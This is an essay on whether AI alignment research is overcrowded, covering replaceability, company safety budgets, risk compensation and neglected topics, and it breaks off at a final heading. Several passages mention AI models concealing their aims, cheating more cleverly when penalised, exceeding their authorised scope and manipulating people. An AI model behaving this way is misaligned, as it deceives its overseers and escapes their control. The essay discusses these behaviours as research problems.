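Attention can be scarce in a field even when jobs are plentiful. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. It found that in subjects that publish many papers each year, the most-cited papers tend to remain the most cited. Researchers in those subjects struggle to get published and read unless they cite work that is already famous, and new papers seldom become famous by gradually gaining attention.

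Chu and Evans's explanation is that nobody can keep up with so many papers, so readers fall back on the ones everyone knows. If this is right, the next original paper in a large field may achieve less than an equally good one in a small field. But they acknowledge in their supplementary information that the passage of time might account for both the growth and the fixed canon. Researchers in a young field may try many approaches until they find a fruitful one, and the field may then grow as a result. In that case, the canon would settle with age even if the field stayed small.

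Alignment is small by these standards. A diligent reader could skim the abstract of every safety paper from the main conferences of 2026. But those papers appeared among about 11,000 others, and many of the people who could use an alignment method are machine learning engineers who read the larger literature. Citations are also a poor measure of success in alignment, because a method that one company adopts to make its models safer does some good even if nobody cites it.

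A blog post about the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can easily check. The gene-editing technique CRISPR and deep learning both spread quickly through large fields because people could try them and see that they worked. A new test that makes a model misbehave should spread the same way. A theory of why a model might hide its aims is much harder to check, so it is more likely to go unread in a crowded field, even though it may be the more important contribution.

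Eminent researchers can also keep others out. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied what happened to subjects in the life sciences after a star researcher died prematurely. The star's collaborators published less in the subject, but people who had never worked with the star published more, and an unusually high share of these outsiders' papers became highly cited. A 2015 working paper by Azoulay and colleagues, which covered 452 deaths, estimated that outsiders published 8.6% more articles on average.

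"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" concludes that outsiders hesitate to challenge a leading scientist who is still alive, and that leading scientists hold on to their position a bit too long. After a leading scientist died, outsiders entered mainly where the remaining researchers were less hostile to outside ideas, so the scientist's allies can go on defending a subject.

This seems to contradict the history of the chemists, whose arrival attracted newcomers. But Weissberger and the others were refugees in a country where universities often refused to hire Jews. They brought unfamiliar knowledge and had little power over anyone's career. The stars in the life sciences, by contrast, were at the top of established fields.

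Elite newcomers to alignment could encourage other researchers or deter them. A Fields medallist who brings new methods and hires other mathematicians may open up a new line of work. But if the same person also advises the main funder and chooses what the largest institute studies, researchers with other ideas might stay away. Alignment depends on a few funders, so one person's opinion can affect many projects. On the other hand, the field is young and its best-known figures disagree about nearly everything, so outsiders don't face an established school of thought as they might in an old branch of biology.

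### Racing to be first

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive includes objective measures of each structure's quality, which hardly any other science has. Hill and Stein used these measures in *Race to the Bottom* (2025) to study how competition affects quality.

In their model, a scientist decides when to stop improving a project and publish it. Waiting makes the work better but gives a rival more time to publish first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so the scientists working on them have the most reason to hurry. The model therefore predicts that work on the most promising projects will be the lowest in quality.

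The data match this prediction. Structures that looked more promising in advance drew more competition, and scientists completed them faster and at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs made publishing first less important, which supports racing as the cause. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

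A newcomer to a crowded topic can thus do harm that a count of researcher-years doesn't measure. Even if she never publishes, the people ahead of her may cut corners because they know she is there. However, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), a separate study of the same archive, found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although the winners received more attention. The losing team's paper may also be useful as a check on the winner's.

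Alignment researchers want credit for their discoveries too, and a fashionable topic can attract many teams at once. Some teams are under less pressure to be first. A nonprofit that evaluates models may care more about whether its results are right, like the biologists whose careers depended less on being first. If there is a deadline, speed also matters more in alignment than in structural biology, so getting a result earlier may justify some loss of quality.

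The comparison is less reassuring about mistakes. Protein structures have quality scores that anyone can look up, and a later team can improve a poor structure. Alignment research has no comparable score, and if a team rushes out a test that fails to detect a model's dangerous tendency, a company might release that model before anyone repeats the work.

### Complaints from inside AI safety

First-hand accounts of crowding in AI safety are weaker evidence than any of these studies. *Is AI safety no longer a scenius?* (2021), a page on the personal wiki Issawiki, takes its title from the musician Brian Eno's word for the creativity of a whole scene. It describes AI safety as almost entirely a volunteer effort until about 2013, and as having since become professional and prestigious. Its author wonders whether to leave for another small field, stay even if the work has become unpleasant, or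 start a small scene inside the larger one.

The wiki's author also quotes Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about how science works. Nielsen enjoys friendly competition in a small pool but hates it when there are "17 people all trying to do exactly the same thing". He adds that the work then doesn't even feel important. Issawiki gives no context for this remark, so Nielsen may not have had AI safety in mind. In another passage, which the wiki's author says is not about AI safety, Nielsen describes a field that is fun with 50 people and overcrowded with 5,000.

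These are anecdotes, and one person's disappointment in 2021 is weak evidence about the much larger field of 2026. Nielsen observes that people in a larger field may feel more competition even when each of them has more resources, so someone can be miserable in a field that is making good progress. But he also thinks researchers become less willing to share when their field is crowded. If that happens in alignment, it will slow everyone down, on top of the effort lost to duplicated work.

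### The cost of changing direction

A funder who sees seventeen people working on one problem and nobody on another would like to pay a few of them to switch. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated what this costs in biomedical research. The US National Institutes of Health sometimes sets aside roughly $2–3 million for projects on a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Myers compared the scientists who applied for this money with those who applied for ordinary grants to estimate how far the money drew people from their usual subjects.

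Myers concluded that it takes a substantial amount of money to get a scientist to work on even a slightly different topic. The economics blog Marginal Revolution posted the abstract of an earlier draft in 2018. According to that abstract, a funder had to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to shift a scientist's direction by one standard deviation, which Myers called a qualitatively small difference. That figure doesn't appear in the abstract of the published article, so it is best treated as a rough estimate. At that price, the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 would shift the research of about a thousand scientists by that amount for one year.

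Myers also found that the scientists who pursued the targeted grants tended to be more productive, which may more than cover the extra cost. A funder who advertises a neglected problem might therefore pay a lot and still get good value.

Moving into alignment is probably easier for many people than moving between topics in biomedicine. A machine learning researcher can keep using much of their software and expertise, whereas a biologist may need different animals, equipment and permits. Applications to MATS also show that many early-career researchers want to enter alignment without any inducement. But an established academic who moves has to give up their reputation and half-finished projects, and alignment funders can't easily replace either.

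Crowding can lead researchers to change fields. Moser and colleagues cite a later paper in which Borjas and Doran documented that American mathematicians switched away from the Soviets' fields to avoid competing with them. Mathematicians need little equipment, which may have made this easier. Alignment researchers on an overcrowded topic might do the same, but they would need to know which other problems are worth their time and find funding. A student who hasn't specialised has much less to give up, so it may be easiest for her to take up a problem that nobody is studying.

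## Would someone else have done the work anyway?

When a Soviet émigré took a post in an American mathematics department, part of what he published replaced work that another mathematician would have done there. An alignment researcher who takes a job, publishes a result or fixes a fault in a company's model may likewise be replacing work that others would have done. How much she adds depends on what employers, rival researchers and AI companies would have done without her.

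### When a candidate declines a job

In its early years, 80,000 Hours used replaceability mainly to argue for earning to give, or taking a well-paid job in order to donate. Few people give away 30% of their income, so a charity almost certainly wouldn't have received that money from anyone else, whereas it could have found another employee. But one of its staff had written in a 2012 master's thesis that the importance of replaceability was highly uncertain and varied from case to case.

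By 2015, 80,000 Hours had seen people use the argument to dismiss both the good they could do at an effective charity and the harm they might do in a damaging job. Both conclusions require a person's true impact to be close to zero. If half of it remains, a very large benefit or harm is still large. 80,000 Hours also raised a moral objection about harm: it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do so. That a colleague would have done the work is a poor excuse for an engineer who makes a model more capable before anyone can control it.

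Because a rejected candidate can do useful work elsewhere, each hire sets off a chain of moves, which an invented case can illustrate. Maya has an offer from an alignment institute, where her work would do 10 units of good a year. If she declines, the institute will hire Ben, who would do 8. What she adds by accepting depends on what Ben would otherwise be doing:

| | Total if Maya accepts | Total if Maya declines | Difference |
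|---|---|---|---|
| Ben has no other job in the field | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Ben does 6 units at a nonprofit, which could replace him with Chloe, a bank programmer | 10 + 6 + 1 = 17 | 8 + 5 = 13 | 4 |
| Ben does 6 units at a nonprofit, which could not replace him | 10 + 6 = 16 | 8 | 8 |

Chloe does 1 unit of good at the bank and would do 5 at the nonprofit. Maya also has to subtract the good she would do in her own next best job.

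Comparing Maya with Ben gives the right answer only if Ben has no other job. If he would leave a nonprofit post that nobody else can fill, Maya's acceptance is worth 8 of the 10 units she appears to produce. If she declined, the institute would lose little, but the nonprofit, which she may never have heard of, would lose Ben's work.

In alignment, the answer probably differs for junior and senior people. Training programmes such as MATS turn away most applicants, so when one person declines a place, someone nearly as good is likely to take it and little is lost. Posts that need experience can stay open for months, so when a senior person declines one, either that post or another probably stays empty. Elite attention can therefore make a person more replaceable, if it brings applicants faster than posts, or less replaceable, if it brings money faster than experienced people.

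Nobody can trace a real chain of replacements for more than a step or two. 80,000 Hours suggests asking the employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you. Beyond that, it advises people to focus on whether the organisation does valuable work, whether the job builds useful skills and connections, and whether it suits them. Someone who suits a job unusually well is probably hard to replace.

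### When someone else would make the discovery

Researchers can be replaceable even if nobody else wants their jobs, because others may make the same discoveries independently. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton observed that the history of science contains thousands of similar discoveries by people working independently. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 cases in 1922. Merton took such cases to suggest that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He noted that this hypothesis was itself an example, since historians, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all arrived at it repeatedly.

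In 1961 he had gone further. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post about his work, quotes his view that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", so only discoveries made by one person need a special explanation. Its example is the English scientist Henry Cavendish, who died in 1810 with many of his findings still unknown. Other people rediscovered them.

Other scientists sometimes took a long time to make the same discovery. Henry Cavendish worked out how the force between electric charges varies with distance more than a decade before Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the law. Cavendish also found the relation between voltage and current 46 years before Georg Ohm did. Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, published in 1866, had little influence until other botanists reached similar results in 1900. If alignment has a deadline, a solution that someone else is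 certain to find within 46 years may come too late to be useful.

We also can't work out from a list of multiple discoveries how common they are, because nobody can list the discoveries that only one person would ever have made. Merton's hypothesis is hard to refute, too, because whenever only one person has made a discovery, Merton's defenders can reply that others would have made it if they hadn't read about it first.

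The value of taking on a project depends on how long the world would otherwise have waited for the result. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a discovery as moving the arrival of information earlier, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 29*. On this account, a discovery is worth only what people gain from having it sooner. Bostrom thought this gain was small for many questions in mathematics and philosophy but large for AI safety. He quoted a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal shows that the winner was capable of doing something important and didn't do it. The reading group discussed whether potential Fields medallists should move into AI safety, and one participant asked why actual medallists shouldn't, as Tsimerman has now done.

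Suppose that two years from now a researcher finds a test that exposes hidden aims in AI models, and that another team would have found it six months later. The test will prevent a catastrophe if it exists before a company is ready to release the first dangerous system, which is equally likely to happen in any of the next 120 months. The researcher's work makes the difference only if the company is ready between months 24 and 30, which has a 5% chance. If nobody else would have found the test in those ten years, her work would make the difference in any of the last 96 months, an 80% chance. Her work is therefore worth a sixteenth as much as it would be if only she could have found the test.

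The wait gets shorter as more teams work on the question. If every team has the same constant chance of success at any moment, then:

average wait = average time one team would need ÷ number of other teams

If a team working alone would need ten years on average to do the work, the average wait for someone else to do it is ten years with one other team and six months with twenty. Under the same assumptions about the release date, and allowing for waits longer or shorter than average, the researcher's chance of making the difference is 55% with one other team and 5% with twenty.

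Elite attention can lower the value of a discovery in this way, but only if the newcomers work on the same question. If twenty teams study popular training methods and none of them is looking for a particular test, their work doesn't make that test arrive any sooner.

Finding the test six months earlier can also matter more or less than it seems. If later research depends on the test, all of it may come half a year sooner. If companies won't use the test until a law requires it, they may start on the same day no matter who finds it. The team that came second can also move on to another problem, though someone else might eventually have solved that one too.

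### When a company would have paid for it

AI companies want some safety research for their own purposes, and they now do much of it. Transformer reports that the work of making models safe has moved from universities to the companies and to nonprofits with more resources than a university laboratory.

In September 2026 a writer on AI safety proposed a simple model of company spending. Harmful behaviour by a company's models damages its brand and invites lawsuits and regulation, so the company has a commercial reason to prevent it. It will fund safety work until another dollar spent on safety brings in no more than another dollar spent on capabilities. Up to that point it would pay for the work anyway. In this model, a person who trains models not to take harmful actions adds roughly nothing, whether she works inside the company or gives it her results from outside. The same is true of a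 charity that pays for such work.

Suppose a company finds it worthwhile to do $100 million of this work. If a charity does $10 million of it for free, the company needs to pay for only $90 million. It can spend the $10 million it saves on making its models more capable.

The writer allowed for several exceptions. People who care about preventing a catastrophe may do the work better than people who only want good scores on visible measures. They may also stop a company from superficially fixing a problem in a way that makes its AI systems deceptive. Some companies might spend money on preventing extinction for its own sake. The model also applies much less to research that helps prevent extinction but does little for profits, to ambitious approaches that no company is likely to try, and to political advocacy.

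An unusually able recruit could even do slight harm, because the company would otherwise have to pay more for an equally good replacement, and it could spend the savings on capabilities. The writer thought this hardly mattered while safety budgets were so small. The savings could also be a benefit if the company would use them well.

The conclusion that such work adds roughly nothing requires the company to cut its own safety work dollar for dollar. It wouldn't if spending on capabilities also had diminishing returns. Suppose that the company has $1 billion to divide and that returns to both kinds of spending are logarithmic, so that it always devotes a tenth of the total to safety. The charity's $10 million is then equivalent to a slightly larger overall budget:

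| | Company's safety work | Charity's safety work | Total safety work | Capabilities work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gift | $100 million | $0 | $100 million | $900 million |
| After the gift | $91 million | $10 million | $101 million | $909 million |

Ten cents of each donated dollar fund extra safety work. The other ninety cents go to capabilities, which a donor worried about AI might consider harmful.

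Timing also matters. *notes on risk compensation*, an economic analysis of existential risk, points out that outside work has its full effect if the company has already made its choices, but the company can offset it if it chooses afterwards. Real companies make some choices before and some after. They set budgets in advance, and their managers may not learn for months that an outside team has done similar work.

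Outside work also isn't always a substitute for what the company does. A free copy of a test the company already runs saves it money, but a much cheaper way to run tests may lead it to run more. That is the hope behind Shah's advice to bring companies fixes that are easy to adopt. Companies also have too little reason to fund basic research that their rivals could use. If four companies would each gain $3 million from a published method that costs $5 million to develop, none of them would develop it alone, even though together they would gain $12 million.

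The model's most doubtful assumption is that safety is a single product. A company can have a strong interest in preventing embarrassing answers and almost none in a theory of why a future model might conceal its aims. If someone else provides a filter for embarrassing answers, the company can spend less on filters, but it has no theory budget to cut. The model is therefore persuasive for work that improves a company's next product, but much less so for the rest of alignment.

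### When safety invites more risk

A company might respond to better safety by taking more risk instead of cutting its safety budget. Economists call this risk compensation. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. *notes on risk compensation* suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method Christiano helped invent, may have had a similar effect. It makes models more reliable, so some companies may have felt comfortable releasing more capable ones.

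In the analysis, a company decides how capable a system to deploy, C, after other people have done an amount of safety work, S. The system either causes an existential catastrophe or brings the company a benefit that grows with C:

chance of survival = e^(−C ÷ S)

company's expected benefit = chance of survival × (C + k)

The variable k is how much better the company considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The company does best by setting C to S − k, or by deploying nothing if S is less than k. When k is zero, C always equals S, and the chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does. When k is positive, the more typical case according to the analysis, additional safety work can lower the chance of survival, because it can lead a company that would otherwise have deployed nothing to deploy something.

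These results are so extreme because the company can always gain by making the system more capable. If its possible gains are limited, survival should first become less likely as safety work increases, and then more likely. The figures below use a k of 10 and an invented limit of 30 on useful capabilities:

| Safety work (S) | C with no limit | Chance of survival | C with a limit of 30 | Chance of survival |
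|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 10 | 61% | 10 | 61% |
| 40 | 30 | 47% | 30 | 47% |
| 100 | 90 | 41% | 30 | 74% |
| 300 | 290 | 38% | 30 | 90% |

Aviation probably went through both stages. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be few crashes. Early improvements led to more deaths because they made more people willing to fly. Later improvements made each flight far safer, because airlines and passengers have little to gain from flying recklessly.

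A commenter on *notes on risk compensation* objected that AI companies might not compensate for safety improvements by taking more risk, because they do so only if they are showing "meaningful restraint", and the commenter saw none at the time. A company that is already going as fast as it can won't speed up when someone makes its models safer. In 2026, however, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Someone who had fixed that fault in September might have brought the release forward. An earlier release would do little harm if the fix was real, but a method that only hid the fault would have removed the company's reason to wait. Another commenter pointed out that when people overestimate a safety project's benefits, the extra risk it encourages can be larger than the risk it removes.

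### When fewer warnings mean less effort

The writer who modelled company budgets also described a slower cycle that includes governments and the public. Warning signs make people more aware of the risk, so they put more effort into safety. This reduces the number of warning signs, so people worry less and do less. If one person's extra safety work prevents warning signs, others may therefore cut back on theirs. Effort settles at a level that looks adequate given the warnings people have seen, but it may be far too low, because a model that only pretends to be safe gives few warnings.

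The cycle can cancel out the benefit of work that no company would have done otherwise. For example, a charity might persuade a company to adopt an expensive safeguard it would never have chosen itself. The safeguard prevents two minor incidents, and legislators who would have reacted to them work on other issues instead.

How much of the effort disappears depends on how strongly people react. Suppose that each incident in a year leads companies to employ 50 more safety researchers, and that every 100 researchers prevent one incident a year. If a charity funds 100 more researchers, the companies eventually employ 33 fewer than they otherwise would, so the total rises by 67. Only a much stronger reaction, or one that continues until the number of incidents returns to its former level, would cancel nearly all of the charity's work.

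The writer acknowledged that real reactions are also late and uneven. Problems can go undetected and then surface in one large incident, as they did with the attack on Hugging Face, and governments may do too little or too much in response. The cycle stops once AI systems are able to take over, because a failure would then be a catastrophe instead of a warning.

The writer gives ambitious alignment research and methods of verifying an AI treaty as examples of work largely outside the cycle, since neither has much effect on the number of incidents. Political advocacy has a similar problem, because technology companies can respond by spending more on lobbying. But the extra lobbying costs them money, they may have a weaker case, and an advocacy group with plans ready could be very influential after a serious incident.

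The writer even suggested that preventing warning signs may be slightly harmful, since a frightening incident could lead to a treaty. The harm would be only slight because small incidents that nobody prevents would prompt the safety work that prevents larger ones. This argument works only if governments respond to a serious incident much better than they have so far. After the July attack, the US government settled for a voluntary accord. An incident large enough to produce a treaty would probably also hurt many people, and nobody can be sure that the AI systems involved would be contained.

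### Worth without being decisive

Suppose two teams independently warn a company about the same fault in a model, and the company postpones the release. Either warning would have been enough, so neither team individually made a difference. But if neither team had warned the company, it would have released the model.

Philosophers call such outcomes overdetermined. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the example of two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. Neither shooter made him worse off than he would otherwise have been, but together they did. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm by itself. Likewise, an act that benefits nobody by itself can be right because it belongs to a set that together benefits people. The two teams can therefore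 be right to issue their warnings.

He did not conclude that people should count their share of whatever their group achieves. In another of his cases, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people elsewhere by yourself while a fifth person takes your place. You should leave, because 110 people then survive instead of 100. Counting shares would wrongly favor staying, since your share of the miners' rescue is 25 lives and you would save only ten elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to an alignment researcher whose team has an equally good replacement ready, if she could do something useful that nobody else would do.

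People seldom know how many contributors a result requires, or whether someone else would take their place. Suppose a government will require a safety measure once enough independent studies support it, and the number needed is equally likely to be anything from one to twenty. If eight other teams will publish studies, a ninth makes the difference only if the government needs exactly nine, and the chance of that is 1 in 20. The ninth study probably changes nothing, but its expected value is a twentieth of the measure's value. If there is a 50% chance that someone else would do a ninth study anyway, the expected value falls to a fortieth. Parfit thought it a mistake to ignore such small chances when the stakes are high. The model of a problem of unknown difficulty applies this reasoning to alignment research as a whole.

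Shapley values are a way to share out the credit. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953. To calculate a person's value, list every order in which the members of the group could have joined, note how much the total rises when she joins in each case, and take the average. The members' values always add up to what the group achieved. With two people, the formula is:

Ines's Shapley value = ½ × (what Ines achieves alone) + ½ × (what both achieve − what Omar achieves alone)

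Suppose that Ines and Omar are working on a fault, and fixing it is worth 100:

| | Either of them can fix it alone | It takes both of them |
|---|---|---|
| Ines's counterfactual impact, if Omar is working on it | 0 | 100 |
| Ines's Shapley value | 50 | 50 |

Ines has a Shapley value of 50 in both cases, but she should make different decisions. If either of them can fix the fault and she could do 30 units of good elsewhere, she should go, because the total would be 130 instead of 100. She would stay if she compared those 30 units with her Shapley value. If the fault needs both of them and she could do 60 units elsewhere, she should stay, because the total would be 100 instead of 60. Here, using her Shapley value would lead her to go. Counterfactual impact gives the right answer both times, so it is the better measure for one person's decision.

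Shapley values are more useful for dividing a prize or judging what people have already done. They can also stop a group from overpaying. If a project worth 100 needs two funders, each can correctly say that it would achieve nothing without them, so each might pay up to 100 and together they could spend 200.

Estimating counterfactual impact also requires guessing what other people will do. When either Ines or Omar could fix the fault, she should leave for the work worth 30 only if she is more than 70% sure that he will fix it without her. If he has an equally good alternative and each is confident that the other will stay, both will leave, and together they will do 60 units of good instead of 130. They can avoid this by talking before they decide. That is harder in a field of thousands of people, but researchers and funders could publish what they plan to work on and update those plans when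 they stop.

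## Which alignment problems still lack people?

If researchers published their plans, a newcomer could see which questions nobody had taken. For now, the nearest substitute is a count of what they have already published. The team that classified papers from the three main machine learning conferences also put each of its 2,328 safety papers under one of 17 topics:

| Topic | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|
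| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 657 |
| Alignment training | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause errors) | 298 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 286 |
| Safeguards | 199 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks that people can't easily check) | 164 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) | 27 |
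| Control (limiting the damage a misaligned model can do) | 9 |
| Model organisms (models with a deliberate fault, built for study) | 5 |
| AI welfare | 2 |
| Six other topics | 190 |

The four largest topics account for 73% of the papers. Researchers cluster this way for ordinary reasons. Students learn their supervisors' methods, reviewers like measurable results, and anyone can study the inside of a small model without asking a company for access. But someone who wants to study scheming, in which a model hides its aims, first has to find or build a model that does it.

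If returns were logarithmic and the two topics were equally important and tractable, one more paper on scheming would be worth 19 times as much as one more on interpretability. That ratio is too high, because each paper received only one label and interpretability is a method that can be applied to problems such as scheming. If a tenth of the interpretability papers (an invented share) also helped to detect scheming, the number of papers on scheming would rise from 34 to 100, and the ratio would fall below seven.

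The count also misses workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, which make up a large part of safety research. This matters most for the smallest topics. Redwood Research, a well-funded laboratory, specialises in control, so the total of nine conference papers is weak evidence of how much work the subject receives. A topic with a small total over eight years may also no longer be neglected. There were almost no papers on scheming until recently, and adversarial robustness was the largest topic until interpretability overtook it in 2023. AI welfare, the study of whether AI systems themselves can be harmed, isn't part of alignment, and philosophers who study it mostly publish elsewhere. The figures are good evidence that attention is uneven, but not of exactly which topics receive the least.

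### Problems that leaders can't see

Some problems may lack people because those in charge don't understand them. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and officials can see and understand it. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand, or in a common blind spot. He treats this as a simple division, though he accepts that it is really a spectrum. His argument goes like this:

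1. Leaders are unlikely to release a system, or let others release it, while a problem they understand looks unsolved.
2. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release forward.
3. Leaders won't wait for solutions to problems they don't understand, so an earlier release leaves less time to solve those.
4. Researchers and funders tend to overlook the same problems as leaders, so few people are working on them.

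Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems does little to prevent an existential catastrophe and may make one more likely, much as work on capabilities does. He considers making an illegible problem legible almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution. He ranks this above working on the solution directly, since a company is unlikely to adopt a fix for something its leaders don't recognise as a problem.

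Suppose a company will release a powerful system as soon as it fixes an obvious fault, which will take five years. A small group needs four and a half years to solve an obscure problem that would make the same system dangerous. If many newcomers help the company fix the obvious fault in four years, it will release the system six months before the group finishes. But if one newcomer persuades the company's leaders that the obscure problem is real, they will wait for the group.

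Many readers asked for examples. Dai's *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize* (2025) lists the problems he has spent years trying to explain, including these:

- Human morality often comes from status games that amplify random parts of what people value, with frightening results.
- AI could give people enormous power, for instance over future space colonies, which might corrupt them or reveal what they were like all along.
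- AI systems could manipulate people, intentionally or not.
- AI systems could be bad at philosophy, so that people who rely on their advice get the hardest questions wrong.

Several of these could remain after alignment had succeeded, because a system that does exactly what its user intends can still corrupt the user.

Dai feels somewhat hopeless about making the whole list legible, even with the greatest plausible effort. Future AI advisers might explain the problems to leaders, but only if they are good at philosophy, and the problem of making them good at it is itself still illegible. After a discussion with a reader, he suggested that it might work better to convince leaders that there are probably important problems neither they nor their advisers can see. Leaders would then know that solving every problem they had identified was not enough to make a release safe.

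### Would leaders really wait?

Several readers doubted that leaders hold back a system just because a problem is visible. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another thought competition would push companies to release a system even if everyone could see it had a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems.

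Dai replied that his argument still works if "legible problems" means only those that would delay a release. The argument does hold under that definition, but it leaves him far fewer problems to warn people away from. News that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic had prompted Dai's post. One commenter thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would slow down because of a poor model spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, so without Carlsmith's work the spec would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

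OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example for Dai, because anyone who helped fix the fault probably shortened the wait. Whether that did any harm depends on what else was wrong with the model and whether anyone would have found it in the extra time.

Working on legible problems may also help researchers solve illegible ones. Dai attributes this defence to Paul Christiano, paraphrasing him. Researchers who want methods that keep working on far more capable systems may first have to learn how to align today's models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback could then be worth developing, even if it also helps companies sell chatbots. Dai would question how much the harder problem depends on the easier one and how promising the methods for it are. Christiano's gloomy 2026 lectures give the second doubt some support. Dai would also ask whether there are even less legible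 problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, although he is suspicious of arguments that a good thing is bad because of how people will react to it. His main example is also reinforcement learning from human feedback. The models Christiano described, which learned to cheat more cleverly when penalised, would be another example. If Wentworth is right, whether a fix conceals another problem matters more than whether the original problem is legible.

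Dai compares equally tractable problems, but one commenter objected that problems seldom are equally tractable. Once researchers can demonstrate a problem in an experiment, leaders can understand it and researchers can test solutions. The best time to work on a problem may therefore be just after it becomes legible, even though more people are working on it by then.

One way to act on both views is to work on problems that companies don't see yet but will see by the time they are about to deploy transformative AI, so that the research is ready when they want it. A reader recalled a 2023 talk in which Buck Shlegeris explained how he chooses projects, and interpreted him as taking this approach. It works for faults that more capable models will make obvious, but Dai doubts that the philosophical problems that concern him will ever become obvious that way.

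### Neglected or hopeless?

Some problems lack people for good reason. The commenter who raised the Pentagon contract suspected that this was true of many entries on any list of neglected alignment problems, and worried that Dai's post could draw scarce talent into "fruitless navel-gazing". Dai referred him to a philosopher who thought some of the problems were important but found little interest in them among AI researchers. Dai's reply provides evidence that the problems are neglected, which nobody disputed, but only one person's opinion that they are worth solving.

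Another commenter pointed out that if a problem is illegible, outsiders can't easily tell which of the people working on it are making progress and which are wasting their time. Funders have the same difficulty, and the researchers themselves may too.

For its *Expert Survey*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) asked 53 specialists to rate areas of technical research separately for importance and tractability. An area with few researchers and high scores for both is a good candidate for a newcomer. One that scores high for importance but low for tractability may be hopeless, at least for now. But each specialist rated only some of the 105 areas, so an area's scores may depend on few opinions. If Dai is right about the problems on his list, they are also the ones experts are most likely to misjudge.

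It also helps to find out why people have stayed away from a topic. In *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gaps* (September 2025), Dickens set aside digital minds and several other topics because he saw "no visible path" to solving them before transformative AI. He had three months for the whole report and found it hard to weigh the importance of these topics, so his view is a weak reason to give up on them. A record of serious but failed attempts would be a stronger reason. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a blog post, names several ambitious research agendas, including attempts to reverse-engineer models and the mathematical work of the Alignment Research Center, and says that none has paid off in a massive way. Even so, interpretability remains the largest topic at the conferences, so researchers evidently don't abandon a subject just because its most ambitious aims are out of reach.

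When nobody has seriously tried, the cheapest way to find out may be to try for a limited time. Suppose a neglected problem has a 10% chance of being tractable. Work on it is worth 100 units of good a year if it is tractable and nothing otherwise, while work on a crowded problem is worth 20 units a year. Over ten years:

| Plan | Expected good |
|---|---|
| Ten years on the crowded problem | 200 |
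| Ten years on the neglected problem | 100 |
| One year on the neglected problem, then whichever is better | 262 |

The trial year is the best plan even though the problem is probably hopeless, but it has to settle whether to continue. A researcher looking for a test that exposes scheming should know after a year whether her early versions catch anything, while someone trying to work out what morality really requires may not know even after ten years whether they are making progress.

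### Many beginners, few managers

Gaps also exist within areas that attract many applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have published about hiring, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026. That is about twice the 1,100 full-time equivalents McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. In governance, the research institute GovAI had 1,300 applicants for its 2026 winter fellowship, according to *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI*.

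These beginners need supervisors. Organisations struggle to find senior researchers, and research managers are especially scarce, though a good manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. A capable head of operations can let an organisation hire several more researchers, but candidates tend to be either committed beginners or experienced people with little interest in the mission. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety. Nearly half the AI company vacancies on 80,000 Hours' job board called for information security skills, which few of the field's programmes teach.

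An experienced manager who will never write a paper might therefore add more to alignment than one more excellent student. The shortage of mentors is probably also one reason some topics still lack researchers. A programme with no mentor in agent foundations can't easily train anyone in it, however many people apply.

The evidence for these shortages is patchy. The review's author had been in the field for four months and found no solid data on whether the field lacks founders or leaders. Much of the information comes from MATS and Coefficient Giving, which may not be typical. Some vacancies may stay open because employers ask for too much. Generalist posts attract hundreds of applicants, but employers reportedly find almost none of them good enough.

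### Too few people at the door

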